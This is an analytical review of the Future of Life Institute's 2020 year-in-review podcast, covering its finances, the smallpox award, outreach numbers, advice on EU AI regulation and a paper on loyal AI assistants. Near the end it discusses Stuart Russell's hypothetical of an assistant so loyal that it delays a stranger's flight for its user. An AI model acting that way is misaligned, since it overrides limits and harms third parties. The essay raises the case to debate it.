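# The Future of Life Institute's podcast review of 2020

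## The episode and the institute in 2020

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the social psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. In FLI's podcast episode *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction*, released on 8 January 2021, Tegmark, Aguirre and five colleagues looked back on the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic and said what they thought was needed in the next year.

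The episode uses the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" throughout. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, defined existential risks for the institute as "events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". The second half of that definition would include a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, even if many people lived through it. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers very great harm worldwide, whether or not the harm ends in extinction.

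Nobody in the episode defined "global catastrophic risk", and the speakers used the term slightly differently. Emilia Javorsky and Lucas Perry thought Covid-19 fell short of one. Aguirre called the pandemic a global catastrophe, though close to the mildest imaginable. The difference matters little, since all three drew the same lesson, that something far worse could happen.

### The episode

Perry, who hosted FLI's podcasts and managed many of its projects, asked the team three questions and also answered them: what was your favourite FLI project of 2020; what are the year's biggest lessons, both from world events and from your own work; and what does 2021 need for "existential safety", meaning protection against existential risks? The timestamps on the Future of Life Institute's podcast site show about 22 minutes for each of the first two questions and under 15 for the third, with the closing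 words at one hour and ten seconds. Tegmark and Aguirre together spoke for about 26 minutes and Javorsky for fewer than five, so the two founders' views take up more of the hour than a list of seven speakers suggests.

| Speaker | Work at FLI | Favourite project of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | President; AI researcher at MIT | The Future of Life Award, given for the eradication of smallpox |
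| Anthony Aguirre | Co-founder; AI policy | A research paper on "AI loyalty", the idea that an AI assistant should put its user's interests first |
| David Nicholson | The Future of Life Award | The Future of Life Award |
| Emilia Javorsky | Lethal autonomous weapons | FLI's part in Recommendation 3C, on AI, in the UN Secretary-General's digital cooperation process |
| Jared Brown | Government affairs | Responses to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, prepared alongside other organisations |
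| Tucker Davey | Communication about advanced AI | Editing a biography of Viktor Zhdanov, one of the award's two winners |
| Lucas Perry | Projects and podcasts | The podcasts, and a YouTube video introducing existential risks |

Three of the seven choices concern smallpox, and three concern the rules that should govern AI. Nobody chose a project on nuclear weapons or present-day biological threats, although the pandemic took up much of the second round of answers.

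The speakers answered in turn without debating one another, and Perry introduced each of them. He asked only one follow-up question in the hour, inviting Tegmark to comment on how badly humanity learns from catastrophes. Davey did not answer the third question. Perry gave some audience figures, but nobody mentioned a budget or set a measurable target for 2021.

No one named an FLI project that had failed. Tegmark recalled that friends had worried the 2020 award would disappoint after the earlier ones, but he said it had turned out very well. Brown regretted having had too little time to think about how societies might cope with a disaster that nobody had prevented. Davey was harsher and feared that much of the progress in AI safety was false progress, but was criticizing the whole field.

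Some of this follows from the format, since people asked for a favourite project will name something that went well. Brown had given another reason in the previous year's team episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019): officials rarely tell advocates why they changed a text, so even the people doing policy work find its benefit hard to see. The January 2021 answers are therefore good evidence of what the team valued but much weaker evidence of its achievements.

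### Staff and money

FLI was very small when the team recorded these answers. It took in $482,479 in 2020 and spent $468,809, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page of figures from the institute's tax filings. Revenue had been above $2 million every year from 2015 and was about $2.4 million in 2019, so it fell by four-fifths in 2020. Spending was the lowest since 2014. None of the seven speakers mentioned this. The institute still had net assets of $2.36 million at the end of the year, enough for about five years of spending at the 2020 rate.

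Some of the income came from other funders in the same field. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, lists a $176,000 grant to FLI for general support in 2020, following similar grants of $100,000 to $250,000 in the previous three years. If FLI received the 2020 grant that year, it made up more than a third of FLI's revenue.

The 2020 filing reports zero for executive pay and for other salaries. Some people may have been paid as contractors, since ProPublica's summary has no line for them. The zeros are consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report*, in which Tegmark and Aguirre described the earlier FLI as small and largely run by volunteers, with "a bare handful of staff". They dated the start of its change into an international organisation to 2021. The 2021 filing is the first to report any pay on those lines, with $62,118 for Aguirre and $124,136 for Brown.

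The change followed a very large gift. FLI's revenue for 2021 was about $549.5 million, more than a thousand times the figure for 2020. ProPublica's breakdown shows contributions of $670.5 million and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets, which means that FLI sold the assets it had received for much less than their recorded value. In its annual report, FLI credited Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with a "large and unconditional donation" in 2021. The report doesn't give the size of the gift, and the tax summary doesn't name donors, but FLI's *Finances* page describes Buterin as its largest donor "by far", so his gift must account for nearly all of the $670.5 million. Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions, according to the same page.

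By July 2021 FLI had announced a $25 million grants programme, more than fifty times its total spending in 2020. Gilgallon credited the money to Buterin and to "the Shiba Inu community", the followers of a cryptocurrency. FLI tied the programme to the pandemic in its announcement, arguing that Covid-19 had shown that civilisation is fragile and copes better with risk when it plans ahead. Several speakers had made the same argument in January, when the institute had limited means to act on it.

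Most of the gift soon left FLI's books. The 2022 filing shows expenses of $379 million and net assets down to $11.6 million, while the annual report for that year lists only $4.4 million in spending on FLI's own activities. The most likely explanation is that FLI moved most of the money to a related charity. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that $45.2 million of the year's $45.4 million in revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related body whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, close to a hundred times its spending in 2020.

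Six of the episode's seven speakers were still at FLI when it compiled its 2022 report, among a staff of about twenty. Tegmark was president, Aguirre executive director, Brown a director of policy, Javorsky head of a new programme on possible futures, Nicholson manager of the award and Perry a podcast host. The staff list does not include Davey.

### Tegmark's written review

Tegmark also wrote a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021). Much of it covers the same items as the episode, including the smallpox award, the UN recommendation, the advice to the European Union, a study of how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and the podcast's audience figures. The written review does not mention the loyalty paper, the Zhdanov biography or the YouTube video.

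The most important of the items that appear only in the newsletter is the UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to make or possess such weapons. Tegmark wrote that the treaty had gathered enough signatures (strictly, ratifications) to enter into force on 22 January 2021. FLI had earlier contributed an open letter supporting the treaty, signed by 30 Nobel laureates and thousands of other scientists. Tegmark hoped that the treaty would stigmatise the new nuclear arms race and push the states driving it to cut their arsenals to the minimum needed for deterrence, a much less demanding goal than the treaty's ban. In the episode, Nicholson spoke at length about why arguments for disarmament fail to move people who believe in deterrence, but she never mentioned the treaty.

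In the newsletter, Tegmark also described the year's losses in arms control. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, had collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire the following month. An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, was accelerating. On the podcast, his example of worsening geopolitics was US relations with China, not with Russia.

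The newsletter is more boastful about policy than the episode. Tegmark wrote that FLI's advice to the US government, the European Union and others had led to "a series of high-value successes". He did not say what they were, so a reader cannot tell how much they amounted to. One may have been the US National AI Initiative Act, a research law that FLI had supported and that the newsletter covers in a separate item. On the podcast, Tegmark said that the world was "making negative progress" on existential risk. The two claims are hard to reconcile, but both could be true, since a small organisation can succeed in persuading governments while the general situation gets worse.

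### The plans from December 2019

A better test of the year is to compare it with the team's stated plans. The Future of Life Institute released its previous team episode on 28 December 2019, with ten speakers, six of whom returned for the 2020 review. The earlier episode was longer and more conversational, and it ended with reasons for hope, whereas the 2020 review ended with lessons. About an hour and six minutes into the earlier episode, Perry asked which directions the team was most excited about for 2020.

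Brown's two answers came closest to a forecast. The first was to work with France, Finland and a UN agency to help carry out the AI recommendation of a UN panel on digital cooperation. A year later Javorsky chose this work as a favourite, and Tegmark's newsletter names France and Finland as partners. The second was to work with like-minded groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, on AI policy in the European Union and elsewhere. In January 2021 Brown thanked both groups, among others, for their part in the responses to the White Paper.

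Two other plans reappear in part. Javorsky had hoped to keep lethal autonomous weapons on the agenda of states at the United Nations. The UN recommendation came to include a line against delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, which Javorsky welcomed, but neither January review describes any progress by states towards binding rules. Aguirre had wanted to extend Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, into a trusted arbiter of disputed facts. In the newsletter Tegmark credited FLI members with free tools for better predictions and for escaping filter bubbles, and a news item announced a Metaculus tournament on forecasting AI. But Aguirre said in the 2021 episode that no trustworthy arbiter of this kind existed, and was still keen to build one.

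Tegmark's two hopes, for public attention and diplomacy, fared worse. He hoped to expose "ethics washing", the use of talk about ethics to avoid rules, and to get people to discuss the malicious use of AI. He also hoped to keep the world from splitting into eastern and western blocs that do not talk to each other. In January 2021 Davey was still asking for a more realistic view of ethics washing, and Tegmark judged that relations between the United States and China had become dramatically worse, which an institute with FLI's budget could hardly have prevented.

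The remaining directions do not come up in either January review as work done:

- support for a new observatory on AI policy at the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which the policy specialist Jessica Cussins Newman had looked forward to;
- a redesign of the FLI website, the plan of its editorial director, Kirsten Gronlund;
- podcast conversations about ethics as a subject in itself, which the producer Ian Rusconi wanted;
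- agreement within FLI and its wider community on how to talk about advanced AI, which was Davey's project.

The work may have happened even though two short reviews don't mention it. Cussins Newman, Gronlund and Rusconi, the people most likely to report on the first three, did not take part in the 2021 episode. The evidence is clearer for Davey, who a year later was still hoping for "more cohesion in the community" about its message, which suggests that the community had not reached that agreement.

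Some of the favourites of January 2021 had not been on the list. Nobody had mentioned the loyalty paper or the biography, which Davey joined at the last minute. The award perhaps needed no announcement because it was a yearly event. Nobody had named pandemic preparedness as a direction for 2020 either, and the episode came out three days before the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

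## The smallpox award and the work for a wider public

Three of the seven favourites came out of the Future of Life Award, which goes each year to people who did a lot for humanity's future but got little credit for it. The 2020 prize of $100,000 went to Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist who died in 1987, and William Foege, an American epidemiologist, for helping to eradicate smallpox. According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), Jaan Tallinn funded the prize and Zhdanov's sons accepted his half. Bill Gates, Anthony Fauci and the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna took part in the online ceremony.

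The earlier awards all concerned nuclear or biological weapons. Vasili Arkhipov, honoured in 2017, was a Soviet naval officer who talked his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear weapon during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Stanislav Petrov, the 2018 winner, ignored a false warning of American missiles in 1983. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, won in 2019 for his part in getting biological weapons banned. Nobody can count the people these three saved, because the wars never happened. Smallpox had killed people every year for centuries, so the 2020 award came with an estimate of the lives saved.

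Zhdanov fits the description of an unsung hero better than Foege. By the time FLI chose him, Foege had directed the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2012. He died in January 2026, aged 89. *Remembering William Foege*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the FLI award alongside his work on smallpox.

### From a speech to a campaign

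In May 1958 the World Health Assembly, where member states decide World Health Organization (WHO) policy, met in Minneapolis. Zhdanov, then the Soviet deputy minister of health, argued that countries could rid the world of smallpox within a decade if they worked together, and he got his own government to donate 25 million doses of vaccine. His stepson Michael explained the reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode with the award's recipients, *Future of Life Award 2020* (2020). The Soviet Union had already eliminated smallpox at home by vaccinating everyone, and Zhdanov wanted to repeat this abroad. The vaccine already existed, so he needed governments to agree to work together.

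FLI's announcement says the Assembly accepted the proposal in 1959 under resolution WHA11.54. The "11" refers to the Eleventh Assembly, which met in 1958, so either the year or the number is wrong. Foege recalled that only three countries backed the idea in the first vote, that the United States and the Soviet Union together won the WHO's agreement in 1964, and that money came only in 1966. His dates don't match FLI's either, but his account shows that the speech did not start a funded campaign. The programme in West and Central Africa began in January 1967, more than eight years after the speech.

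An essay on Zhdanov published by the Future of Life Institute (2020) compares him with D. A. Henderson, the American who ran the WHO campaign. According to the essay, Henderson was carrying out other people's intentions, and somebody else would have done the job nearly as well if he had turned it down, whereas Zhdanov created the idea. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but the same reasoning could also reduce Zhdanov's share. Foege attributed the proposal to "Dr. Zhdanov and others", and a country that had ended smallpox at home had its own reasons for wanting it gone elsewhere. Another Soviet official might have made the same speech a few years later, though millions of people would have died because of the delay.

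Foege developed his method of targeted vaccination because he was short of vaccine. He was working at a medical centre in eastern Nigeria when he was called to an outbreak, a month before the vaccine for the new programme was due. Local missionaries talked by radio every evening, so Foege divided the area among them and asked each to send runners to the villages the next day. Twenty-four hours later he knew exactly which villages had smallpox. He used most of his vaccine there and the rest in marketplaces where he thought the disease might spread next. The outbreak stopped with less than 7% of the population vaccinated, although the accepted view at the time was that it took 80%.

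The method became known as surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination:

1. Searchers look for the virus by asking about sick people and by checking for pockmarks, which show where it has been.
2. The team isolates each patient, usually at home.
3. It vaccinates the household, the patient's contacts and a ring of people living nearby.
4. It keeps searching, and draws a new ring around any new case.

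It works because the vaccine protects people even if they get it on the day they are exposed. A team that finds cases quickly can therefore prevent the next round of infections without vaccinating everybody else. Eastern Nigeria was free of smallpox in six months. The 20 countries of West and Central Africa were free of it in three and a half years, against a target of five.

India was a much harder test. In October 1973 Foege's teams spent six days searching two states, expecting few cases because it was the low season, but they found 10,000 new ones. Some people suggested never searching again, since the teams could not respond to so many. Foege decided to search every month instead, and the searchers began going house by house, leaving chalk marks on doors so that inspectors could check their work. Containment took longer to get right. By May 1974 the state of Bihar alone was reporting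 1,500 new cases a day, each needing its own investigation, and at one point the campaign was paying about 100,000 guards to stand outside patients' houses and make sure visitors were vaccinated. Twelve months later India had no smallpox.

Zhdanov and Foege shared the prize for rather different ideas. Zhdanov favored the Soviet model of vaccinating the whole population, which Michael still defended as the ideal in the interview. Foege had found that a campaign could skip mass vaccination. Zhdanov's proposal got the world to attempt eradication, which Foege's method made achievable with the vaccine and staff available.

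### Audacity, cooperation and trust

Tegmark concluded that people are at their best when they set audacious goals and then team up to reach them. The history supports him only in part, because two earlier eradication campaigns were also audacious and failed. Foege said that because of those failures, many people at the WHO had no interest in a smallpox campaign and some hoped it would fail. The yellow fever campaign collapsed when monkeys, which nobody could vaccinate, turned out to carry the virus. The malaria campaign came before the tools were good enough. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it spread only between people, left visible marks and had an effective vaccine, so its eradication supports a narrower lesson than Tegmark's.

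Nicholson's lesson about rivals is better supported. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Nicholson said that smallpox would still be with us if the two superpowers had not let their experts work on it together. Foege's account of the votes supports this, since the Soviet proposal made almost no progress until the United States joined in. It helped that eradication benefited both sides and neither had to give anything up, whereas an arms agreement requires each side to accept limits on its own forces.

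Nicholson also thought the story usually leaves out social trust, meaning the willingness of ordinary people in poor countries to cooperate with health workers. Foege's searches depended on it, since villagers had to say who was ill. But he also relied on paid guards, and he met people who profited from the disease. In parts of West Africa, healers kept scabs from their patients and used them to start new outbreaks when business was slow. So the campaign needed trust, but it also had to plan for people who did not cooperate.

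### How many lives?

Tegmark said that smallpox killed 15 million people in 1967, the year he was born. The WHO's commonly quoted estimates for that year are 10 to 15 million cases and about 2 million deaths, so he seems to have confused cases with deaths. At the death rate he gave, about a third, 15 million deaths would require 45 million cases. The true rate was lower partly because some strains were mild. Foege put the death rate at 1 or 2% in Ethiopia and 30% in India.

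FLI also gave two totals for the disease's final century. Perry's introduction to the recipients' episode gives 300 million deaths in the 20th century, while the award announcement gives 500 million in smallpox's "last century". Both could be true if that "last century" began in the 1870s, but smallpox would then have had to kill more than twice as many people per year before 1900 as after. Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020) gives 500 million deaths for the 20th century alone.

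The figure that matters most for the award is the 200 million lives saved. Axios credited it to FLI, but FLI took it from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which it cites for "close to 200 million". It matches a simple sum, 5 million deaths a year for the 40 years after eradication. The result depends almost entirely on the yearly number:

| Assumed deaths a year without eradication | Total over 40 years |
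|---|---|
| 5 million, which yields the UNICEF figure | 200 million |
| 2 million, the WHO estimate for 1967 | 80 million |
| 2 million in 1967, rising with world population | about 140 million |
| 15 million, Tegmark's figure for 1967 | 600 million |

Tegmark's two numbers are inconsistent, since 15 million deaths a year would have added up to far more than 200 million. The UNICEF figure is right only if smallpox would have killed more than twice as many people a year as it did in 1967. That might have happened if vaccination had lapsed, but it was spreading, and deaths could just as easily have kept falling. An estimate of around 100 million seems easier to defend. Saving that many lives would still be among the largest benefits any public health campaign has produced, and the case for the award doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

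### The Zhdanov biography

Davey had edited the English version of a short book about Zhdanov by his widow, *Viktor Zhdanov—my Husband, Elena Tatulova's Diary*. Davey told its story as a tragedy. Zhdanov wanted to work with scientists everywhere, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, stopped him from travelling or having foreign guests. Informants sabotaged his work. He received death threats, was losing control of his institute, and became so stressed that he had a stroke and died ten days later. Davey said "the pressure from the KGB led to him dying".

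FLI cautioned that the widow wrote the book under a pseudonym and that, although the story is real, many of the names are fictitious. (Davey called her Elena, her pseudonym, but her name was Alissa.) Michael said that he could recognise all the characters, but that she had thought of the book more as a love story than as a memoir. A reader can learn a good deal from it about life in Soviet science, but it is weak evidence about who did what to whom.

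The family's account in the Future of Life Institute interview confirms part of what Davey said. Michael described anonymous letters and nasty phone calls meant to discredit his stepfather, who had annoyed officials by seeking Western contacts and promoting Jewish colleagues. But he did not say the KGB wrote the letters. Zhdanov's son Victor remembered that his father had a bad heart and had already suffered a couple of milder attacks. Years of harassment may well have hastened Zhdanov's death, but these accounts do not show that the harassment caused it.

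Other details don't fit Davey's version. Zhdanov's study wall held 50 to 70 souvenirs from countries he had visited, so the authorities can't have kept him at home all the time. He also held the Order of Lenin, although Davey said he got no awards, and Victor remembered how proudly his father hung up the Bifurcated Needle, an honour for people who had worked on smallpox eradication. Zhdanov was an insider who ran into serious trouble, so the story of a lone scientist against the state is too simple.

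### The question of biological weapons

Some biographical accounts also say that Zhdanov chaired the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics, which has been linked to the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry*, the Soviet government set up the council in 1972 with members from the military, the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences. The next year it created Biopreparat to carry out the council's programme. Biopreparat, whose institutes developed biological weapons, was officially civilian, but the Defence Ministry funded it and a lieutenant general ran it.

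The council was real and closely linked to the weapons work, but it is less clear whether it directed that work. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, held two other men responsible for the expansion of the early 1970s: the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership of the value of genetic engineering, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side. An earlier article, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), identifies the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate as the lead agency and says the civilian institutes followed its orders. Neither FAS nor Zilinskas's account of the decision connects Zhdanov with the programme. He was a senior virologist and could plausibly have chaired the council, but this evidence does not establish that he headed the body in charge of Soviet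 biological weapons.

If he did chair it, he and Meselson are an uncomfortable pair of winners. Meselson received the 2019 award for his work towards the 1972 convention against biological weapons, and the council's programme was part of the Soviet effort that violated it. Smallpox was one of the weapons. Zilinskas attributes an outbreak at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, to an open-air test of smallpox. He dates it to 1972, but *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002), which draws on an official Soviet report, dates it to 1971. Either way, the Soviet military was spreading the virus while Foege and others were tracking down its last cases. Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating.

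FLI honoured Zhdanov for the 1958 proposal, and none of this diminishes it. But it is relevant to Davey's wish to hold him up as a role model. FLI's announcement doesn't mention the council, and a sentence on what is and isn't known would have been enough.

### Podcasts and a video

Perry's favourite work was meant for people who had never thought about existential risk. He argued that the public and governments don't understand such risks even in simple terms, and so don't take them seriously. He thought it was very hard to get anything done without basic awareness. He wanted outreach to both a broad audience and officials who could shape laws and institutions.

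He said that FLI's podcasts had about 300,000 listens in 2020, with growth of 23%, and that the YouTube video *This $8 Trillion Coronavirus Mistake Could Kill 100%* had about a million views. If both podcast numbers refer to yearly listens, the 2019 total was about 244,000. FLI made the video with the educational company Pindex, and the actor Stephen Fry presents it. It introduces the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

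These are respectable numbers for an institute as small as FLI then was. People could find the material, and more of them were starting it. But the numbers don't measure how many people there were, since one regular listener can account for dozens of listens, or how much anyone heard. The podcast's guests included Yuval Noah Harari, Sam Harris and Steven Pinker, whom Perry valued for their large followings, but some of those followers may have come for the guest and not returned. The video may also have drawn viewers because its title promised something about the coronavirus in a year when many people were looking for that.

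The bigger problem with the counts is that they don't show whether the podcast reached people outside the filter bubble. Perry had warned that people inside one misjudge how much everyone else knows. A podcast about existential risk is likely to attract people who already care about it, and 300,000 listens from them would do little about the problem he described. To find out whether the outreach was working, FLI would have had to ask listeners what they believed before and after, and whether any of them worked in government. Perry would have learned more from a few hundred answers than from another 23% of growth.

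## Advice on AI regulation and the proposal for loyal assistants

Brown, Aguirre and Javorsky each chose a project aimed at policymakers. Brown's, which had the nearest deadline, was FLI's response to a White Paper on regulating AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the White Paper in February 2020 and asked for comments. It proposed that AI systems in high-risk uses should pass a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Other systems would be subject only to existing law and could carry a voluntary label. FLI's *Additional Comments on the "White Paper"* made ten recommendations. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the recommendations can now be compared with the law.

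### Systems that keep learning

FLI was most concerned about what it called continual self-learning systems, which keep learning from their users after sale. A check before sale works for a product that stays the same, but a year later one of these systems may behave quite differently from the version that passed. FLI acknowledged that such systems were not yet common but expected them to spread.

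It used two imaginary products to explain the problem. Company X sells a voice assistant, and every device relies on one central model that learns from all the customers. The model changes, but Company X can monitor the changes and an assessor can retest it. Company Y sells office cleaning robots, which a customer might disconnect from the network for privacy or security. Each robot then learns on its own the layout of the office and how long to leave a half-full coffee cup before clearing it away. Soon every robot has a different model, all of them privately held and some holding sensitive data, so an assessor has no single model to test.

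FLI wanted officials to decide at each assessment when the next one was due. The interval would depend on factors like how much the system was learning, how far its surroundings differed from its training data, and whether anyone was likely to manipulate it. FLI had only rough ideas for the robots. The terms of sale could let the producer have a random sample audited anonymously, or the customer could take over the legal duty to keep the robot safe.

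The AI Act mainly ties new assessments to events instead of dates. According to the 2024 text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page (the EU amended parts of the article in July 2026), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. According to the Commission's *Recital 128*, the first assessment must also have covered those changes. The provider therefore has considerable control over when a new assessment is due, because it describes in advance how far the system may change.

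*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through some hard cases. In one, an employer regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. It is unclear whether this is a substantial modification. In another, a hospital's risk-scoring system gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably needs no new assessment, but a separate alarm system that uses the scores may get worse even though nobody has changed it. FLI's periodic checks would eventually have caught a problem in the hiring system, but they would probably have missed one in the alarm system, because the alarm system itself had not learned anything.

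The Act's one fixed time limit applies to certificates from outside assessors, which expire after four or five years at most. But providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems and never need a certificate. FLI's two examples probably fall outside these rules, since answering questions at home is not a listed high-risk use and clearing coffee cups is not a safety function.

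### Monitoring, risk tiers and harm to society

FLI's advice and EU law match most closely on the duty to monitor. FLI asked producers to keep testing products already on the market and to follow new safety research, and suggested hotlines and rewards for people who report faults. The European Union's *Article 72* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a system's life. This goes further than FLI's request because it also covers systems that don't learn after sale. It would be less useful for a disconnected robot, whose data never reaches the producer.

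FLI also objected to having just two categories, high-risk and everything else, because companies would have a strong incentive to argue that their systems were not high-risk. It pointed to a German proposal with five levels, running from no special rules to a ban. The Act bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. For certain other systems, such as chatbots, it mostly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The German proposal's second level was stricter and would have required a published risk assessment and monitoring for systems with only some potential for harm.

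FLI also wanted assessors to count a system as high risk if its harms were too small to notice in any one person but could be very large in total. A recommendation system, for example, might lead each user to buy one unnecessary piece of clothing a year, or make each slightly less keen to vote. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not ordinary shopping and news recommendations. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to consider risks to society as a whole.

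This is not yet working in practice. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products.

### Who pays when a system learns something harmful

EU product law gave producers two defences that FLI wanted to restrict. Under the development risk defence, a producer was not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. FLI argued that producers of systems that keep learning should not be able to use this defence, because such systems are already known to develop in unforeseen ways. The later defect defence covered faults that did not exist at the time of sale. FLI argued that it should not apply when the harm comes from the system's learning, because the customer paid for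 a system that learns. FLI would still have allowed this defence if the customer had refused safety updates or deliberately trained the system to do harm.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, addresses much of FLI's concern about liability. It counts software as a product, which settles another question FLI had raised. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Producers can no longer use the later defect defence for faults in software or updates that remain under their control. The development risk defence remains available, although member states may exclude it under certain conditions.

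The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not, for example, discrimination by a hiring system. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove such claims under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The national laws of the 27 member states therefore still govern many of the immaterial harms that FLI worried about.

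### Whose ideas were they?

Brown said on the podcast that European politicians and officials had received the responses well. He offered no other direct evidence of influence, and others also backed most of the ideas. Two allied groups sent their own responses in June 2020. Oxford researchers sent the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and a largely Cambridge-based group sent *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020).

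| FLI's request | Who else had raised it |
|---|---|
| Repeated checks on systems that keep learning | The White Paper itself; both allied groups wanted controls after sale |
| A duty to monitor | German product law and EU medicines rules already had one |
| Narrower liability defences | The Commission's expert group on liability, in 2019 |
| Several risk tiers | Germany's Data Ethics Commission, in 2019; Belfield and colleagues |
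| Harm to society | Centre for the Governance of AI; Belfield and colleagues |
| The same legal duties for AI as for the professional it replaces | Belfield and colleagues |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Centre for the Governance of AI |

The three organisations had worked together, so their responses were not independent. FLI and the Cambridge group used the same wording when they wrote that a professional's duties should be "reciprocated by the responsible agent making use of the AI system". The groups disagreed on some points. The Oxford researchers supported the White Paper's test for high-risk uses, while FLI thought a two-way split would leave most AI systems with too little scrutiny.

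FLI also organised support from scientists through its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), which had more than a hundred signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They urged the Commission to resist companies that wanted weaker rules, and to write laws for the AI of the future, which would be "more general, more continually learning". This was good advice, but the Commission did not fully take it. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU added one during the negotiations. FLI was probably one of several advocates for ideas that the Commission was already considering.

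### What a loyal assistant would be

Aguirre's project, a proposal for loyal AI assistants, was more original. Doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their clients' interests first, but nobody owes this duty to users of Alexa or Siri. On the podcast, Aguirre pointed out that a map service could send drivers past an advertiser's shop without their ever knowing. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls a system loyal to the degree that its design serves to "minimize, and make transparent, conflicts of interest" and that it puts users' interests first.

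They proposed four groups of criteria for assistants that companies could build soon:

- Value alignment. Designers remove clear conflicts of interest, tell users plainly about any that remain, and reveal what the system is trying to maximise. Ideally users can adjust the trade-offs, such as price against speed, and the system learns their values from their choices.
- Decision transparency. The system explains the choices it makes for the user, who can step in when it goes wrong.
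- Data integrity. The system keeps track of where data came from and who has rights over it.
- Personal privacy. The system shares only what a task requires and warns of the risks.

Aguirre and his co-authors thought that requiring companies to declare their conflicts of interest would fail in one of two ways. Companies would bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads, or, if the law forbade that, users would see so many that they dismissed them like privacy notices. Aguirre and his co-authors wanted instead to change how companies earn money, because the conflict will keep coming back if revenue depends on what an assistant recommends. They preferred a subscription or a price included in the cost of a phone, but admitted that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who could afford them.

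Stuart Russell had raised a harder problem, that an assistant can be too loyal. In his example, a user accidentally books a twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife on the same evening as a dinner with the secretary-general, and the assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell wanted AI systems to weigh the consequences for everyone.

Aguirre and colleagues replied that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's values, and a decent user would not want to delay a planeload of people for his dinner. For users who are not decent, they added a required minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits, and they accepted that bad actors would still misuse their assistants. But both additions restrict the assistant's loyalty, and only those restrictions would protect the other passengers from a selfish user. Russell's objection therefore succeeds in part,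 because loyalty can settle a conflict between a user and the company that made the assistant but not one between the user and everybody else.

### From the paper to the EU comments

Brown had commented on a draft of the loyalty paper, and three of FLI's ten recommendations to the Commission drew on the same ideas. FLI recommended that a company using AI to give financial advice should owe the customer the same duties as if an employee had given the advice. Where no such duty existed, the company should have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a map service favouring certain restaurants. Finally, assessors of high-risk systems should treat disloyalty as a harm in itself. FLI gave the hypothetical example of a teaching system that seems to choose the best articles for a student but actually promotes a sponsor's view of smokeless nicotine.

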